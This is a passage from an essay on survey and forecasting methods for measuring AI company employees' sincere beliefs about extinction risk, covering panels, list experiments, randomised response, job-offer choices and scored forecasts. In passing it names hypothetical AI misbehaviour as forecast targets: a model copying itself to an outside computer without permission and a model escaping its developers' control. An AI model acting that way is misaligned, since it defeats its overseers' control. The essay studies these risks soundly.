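Nobody designed these records for research, and none covers everyone. A panel survey, which questions the same people repeatedly, could do better. Ideally a university would run it, using company staff lists that give each person's joining date and rank. Recruits would answer in their first week, before colleagues had much chance to influence them, and then every six months. They would also give a private email address so researchers could reach them after they left.

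These answers would let researchers use the formula for splitting up a change in average belief to separate the effects of hiring, departures and changes of mind. Researchers should measure the effect of departures using the last answers people gave before leaving. They should treat later answers more cautiously, because someone who sounds more worried a year after leaving may have been holding back before, or may want to justify having left.

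The panel could also test Samuel Marks's remark that senior employees are more concerned, by comparing senior and junior staff who joined in the same year. If both groups were equally concerned, the difference Marks described probably came from senior people having joined earlier. University researchers and people who declined job offers should answer the same questions, to show whether opinion was also changing outside the companies.

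The questions would have to distinguish the death of all humans from permanent disempowerment, and the next ten years from the next hundred. Even then, people may mean different things by the same number. Axios notes that inside a laboratory, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. To check for this, the survey could also ask about a more familiar risk, such as the chance of a nuclear war that kills a million people by 2100. If a group's estimates for AI fell while its estimates for nuclear war stayed the same, the fall would probably not be due to a general change in how its members use percentages.

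AI Impacts has worked out many of the practical details. It kept its questions almost identical from year to year and tested them by asking people to explain aloud what they thought each one meant. Its 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views on extinction would have no special reason to reply. It also sent many reminders and looked up details of people who hadn't answered to see how they differed from those who had. A panel could copy all of this, although its members would know the subject after the first round. AI Impacts offered $50, which won't persuade many people with millions in shares, so the panel would need a better incentive, perhaps half an hour of working time.

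A low response rate could still leave the results inconclusive. Suppose 35% of those who reply are believers. If only 15% of staff reply, which was the response rate in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the true share among all staff could be anywhere from about 5% to 90%, depending on the views of those who didn't reply. If 70% reply, the range narrows to between 24.5% and 54.5%. The extremes are unlikely in either case, but a survey with a 15% response rate could fairly be criticized for not ruling them out.

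A panel that began now would also be too late to measure what people believed in 2015 or 2021. Asking early employees what they believed then wouldn't help much, because people tend to recall their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were. Researchers would still need the closed records to study those earlier beliefs.

### Who might be listening

Employees have to feel safe before they will answer honestly. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, argue that a sensitive question distorts someone's answer only if the person has an audience in mind, thinks this audience could learn the answer, thinks it prefers a particular answer, and expects bad consequences from giving a different one. All four conditions can easily hold when the audience is an employer.

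Some people in the industry do seem to expect to be penalized for raising concerns. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports that 82% of AI workers in one survey had kept quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. When asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted and 40% fear of losing shares. The percentages deserve little trust because the survey came from a marketing agency, and it also counted concerns about a product's accuracy, which are very different from fears of extinction.

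The July 2026 letter from AI company employees is firmer evidence. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list of signatories saved on 28 July, lists 1,134 people, 267 of whom withheld their names. Anthropic had 533 signatories and OpenAI had 330, or about 10% and 7% of their staff by the nearest available headcounts. The difference is in the direction Jacob Coxon's comparison of the two companies would suggest, but it is small, and Anthropic's staff may simply have felt freer to sign.

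### The list experiment

A list experiment estimates how many people hold a sensitive belief without asking anyone about it directly. Researchers divide respondents at random into two groups. People in the first group see four harmless statements, such as "I have worked at a university" and "I cycle to work", and say only how many are true of them. People in the second group see the same four statements plus a fifth, "I think there is at least a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone". If the first group's average is 1.90 and the second's is 2.25, the fifth statement is true of about 35% of people. The researchers can't tell whether it is true of a particular person in the second group unless that person answers "none" or "all five".

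This protection makes the estimate less precise, because half the respondents never see the sensitive statement and the harmless statements add noise to the other half's answers. Blair and colleagues calculate that, with typical lists and 2,000 respondents, the estimate has about 14 times the variance of one from a direct question. Giving every respondent two different lists, with the sensitive statement on only one of them, roughly halves the variance.

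### Randomised response

Randomised response uses a die roll to conceal each respondent's true answer. Suppose the question is again whether AI has at least a 10% chance of killing everyone. Each respondent rolls a die in private. Anyone who rolls a one must say yes, anyone who rolls a six must say no, and everyone else answers truthfully. The researchers never see the roll, so they can't tell whether a yes is the respondent's own answer or one the rules required.

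Of 600 respondents, about 100 say yes because of the die, 100 say no because of it, and 400 tell the truth. If 40% of the whole group, or 240 people, say yes, subtracting the 100 forced answers leaves 140 honest yes answers out of 400, so the true share is 35%.

Peeters, Lensvelt-Mulders and Lasthuizen (2019), in *A Note on a Simple and Practical Randomized Response Framework*, give the general formula. Let *t* be the chance of being told to answer truthfully, *f* the chance of a forced yes, and *y* the share of respondents who say yes. The estimated true share is

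(*y* − *f*) / *t* = (0.40 − 0.167) / 0.667 = 0.35.

With *n* replies, its standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the result, is

√(*y*(1 − *y*) / *n*) / *t* = √(0.40 × 0.60 / 600) / 0.667 = 0.03,

or 3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 29% to 41%. The table compares this with the other methods when the true share is 35%. The figures for lists assume that the harmless statements vary as much as they did on average in the studies that Blair and colleagues collected.

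| Method | Standard error with 600 replies | Replies needed for a standard error of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 1.9 points | about 250 |
| Randomised response | 3.0 points | 600 |
| Two lists | about 5.3 points | about 1,850 |
| One list | about 7.5 points | about 3,700 |

Randomised response suits AI companies better than a list experiment, because the groups that matter are small. Anthropic had about 300 employees in late 2023, so a list experiment could provide almost no information about those who remain.

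The method also works for questions with more than two possible answers. Peeters and colleagues describe a digital spinner that tells three quarters of respondents to answer truthfully and assigns the rest one of six answer categories at random. If the categories were ranges of probability, researchers could see how high people's estimates were as well as whether they passed 10%.

Even with the die, a yes is only partly deniable. A believer says yes five times out of six, and anyone else one time out of six. If 35% of staff are believers, a yes raises the chance that the person is one to 73%. Three yeses in successive surveys, with a new roll each time, raise it to over 98%, so repeating the question would gradually reveal what each panel member believes. To prevent this, researchers could ask a random half of the staff the protected question in one survey and the other half in a later one.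 Nobody would answer twice, and the averages for people who stayed would still be comparable.

### Whether the protection works

Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro, in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, checked the list experiment and randomised response against a real vote. In 2011 Mississippi rejected an anti-abortion amendment that many people were reluctant to admit opposing. In the 19 counties studied, 65% of voters had voted no, but only about 30% said so when asked directly. The list experiment came closer to the true result, and randomised response came closest.

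Other tests have gone badly. In *More is not always better*, Höglinger and Jann let online workers play dice games for a $2 bonus and then asked whether they had cheated. In one game about a quarter had cheated, but direct questions and forced randomised response both gave estimates below 5%. In the other game, the forced-response estimate was slightly negative, which can happen only if people disobey the instructions. Another version of the method made about one in ten honest players look like cheats.

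Vosgerau (2018), in *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth*, offers an explanation based on nine experiments. Innocent people feared that answering yes would look like a confession, even when the instructions required that answer. An engineer at OpenAI who thinks the talk of extinction is silly might likewise refuse to say yes when the roll of a die requires it.

A computer can solve the problem of disobedience by changing some answers after people give them. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) tested this at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, using a survey that automatically recorded a random subset of answers as complaints, whatever the worker had said. After correcting for the false complaints, reports of physical harassment rose by 290%, from 1.5% of workers to about 6%. Reports of threatening behaviour,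 which workers were already more willing to make, rose by 45%. The survey covered 2,245 workers, according to VoxDev.

An AI company's survey could do the same in both directions, recording a random sixth of answers as yes and another sixth as no, whatever the employee answered. The arithmetic would match that for the die. Because the stored data would contain these errors, a manager or lawyer who obtained the file could not be sure what any employee had said. Staff might value that protection after Brockman read his diary aloud in court, but they would still have to trust that the software worked as promised.

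### Measuring pretence

Protection may be unnecessary. Across 30 years of list experiments, Blair and colleagues found that fear or embarrassment usually shifted answers by less than 10 percentage points. With 1,000 respondents, a direct question gives a better estimate than a single list unless the shift exceeds about 5.5 points. But some shifts are much larger. Zhou (2019) cites a study of vote buying in Nicaragua in which the rate was 2.4% when researchers asked directly and 24.3% when they asked indirectly.

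*When to Protect* recommends combining protected and direct questions to find out whether people need the protection. At an AI company, the gap between the two sets of answers would also come closest to measuring pretence. Suppose 60% of Anthropic's staff say they believe in the extinction risk when asked directly, but only 45% do under protection. Many of them would resemble Chloe, the invented engineer who repeats what everyone says at lunch. At OpenAI the gap might go the other way, with 20% admitting the belief when asked directly and 30% under protection. With 1,500 replies to each version, researchers could detect a gap of about five points. They could not detect self-serving beliefs this way.

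The gap might also depend on rank. In *Social desirability bias in attitudes towards sexism and DEI policies*, Boring and Delfgaauw (2024) used a list experiment on workers in five male-dominated industries in France and the United States. Workers' stated views on sexism and diversity policies differed from their actual views, and the difference was larger among managers. If senior staff at Anthropic are similarly practised at giving the approved answer, Marks may have overestimated how worried they are.

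### Putting a price on safety

People can state any belief in a survey without giving anything up, so the panel should also have them choose between job offers. The offers would vary at random in salary, in computing power per researcher, and in safety commitments, such as a right for outside evaluators to block a release. Chloe, who loves research, would accept a lower salary for more computing power, while Anna, who fears extinction, would accept one for the evaluators' right to block a release.

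In a simple model, an offer's value to an employee is *a* times the annual salary in thousands of dollars, plus *b* if the offer includes the safety commitment. If offer A is worth *d* more than offer B, the chance of choosing A is 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)). Researchers would estimate *a* and *b* from many choices, and *b*/*a* would be the salary, in thousands of dollars, that people would give up for the commitment. If *a* is 0.01 and *b* is 1.5, the commitment is worth $150,000 a year, and about 62% of people would take a $400,000 job with the commitment over a $500,000 job without it.

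The researchers could make the choices real by carrying them out for one participant in 50. An employee might choose, for example, between a $20,000 bonus and $60,000 for independent safety research. These sums are small to someone with $40 million in shares, so the experiment would work better if employees chose whether to give up a percentage of their future share grants.

The results would be better evidence of motives than of beliefs. Ben fears extinction but works for the pay, so he would make much the same choices as Dev, who has no such fear. Anna might refuse to pay for outside evaluators because she thinks they would achieve nothing. Researchers should therefore also ask how much each commitment would reduce the danger.

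### Why nobody can bet on extinction

A bet on human extinction is a poor test of sincerity because a person who bets on extinction and wins will not be alive to collect. Someone who is certain of extinction therefore has no more reason to take the bet than someone who thinks the idea is nonsense.

A loan avoids this problem by paying the believer first. A sceptic lends the believer $1,000 today, and the believer repays it with interest in ten years if everyone is still alive. Suppose the believer would ordinarily accept 5% a year, and so repay $1,629. If they put the chance of extinction in that time at 10%, they should be willing to promise up to $1,810, because they see only a 90% chance of having to pay. That raises the interest rate to about 6.1%, an increase small enough to be easily hidden by differences in people's patience or need for cash. The test works better for someone as pessimistic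 as Daniel Kokotajlo. A believer who saw a 70% chance of catastrophe in the same ten years should accept a rate of about 18%.

### Forecasts that come due

Forecasts of nearer events avoid this problem. Employees could give probabilities for 20 events that might happen by the end of 2027, such as a developer confirming that a model copied itself to an outside computer without permission. Amodei's warning about a swarm of AI agents also has a deadline, but nobody can score it without a probability.

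A common measure is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Someone who thinks an event has probability *q* but reports *p* can expect a score of

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²,

which is lowest when *p* = *q*. With a prize for the best average, exaggerating the danger and playing it down would both be costly.

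If a worried employee gives each of the 20 events a 40% chance and a calm one gives each 5%, the worried employee will get the better average score when five or more events happen, and the calm one will otherwise. If a company's staff repeatedly expected less trouble than occurred, while outsiders with the same information did not, that would be good evidence of self-serving belief. A single year would prove little, because one bad incident could trigger several of the events.

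Someone can forecast break-ins accurately and still be wrong about extinction, so researchers could also ask for the chance of extinction if a given event happens and if it doesn't. Suppose an employee gives the event a 20% chance and puts extinction at 30% if it happens and 5% if it doesn't. Their overall estimate should be 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. If the event happens and they still say 10% instead of 30%, they have either learned something else reassuring or found a reason to discount evidence they had agreed in advance would alarm them. Staff who repeatedly discounted alarming events but accepted reassuring ones at face value would be showing the bias that the bargaining experiments found.

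### From belief to conduct

All these methods measure what people think, which may have little effect on what their companies do. An outside auditor could test this by having the executives who approve major launches each submit a sealed estimate, before every launch, of the chance that the new model will escape its developers' control. After 30 launches, the auditor could check whether the executives had delayed or changed the ones they thought most dangerous. If they had treated those launches like the others, their fear, even if sincere, would not be guiding their decisions.

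The auditor would also have to record projects that executives abandoned early, or the most cautious decisions would be missing. And executives might write down smaller numbers than they believed, knowing that a court could one day unseal them.
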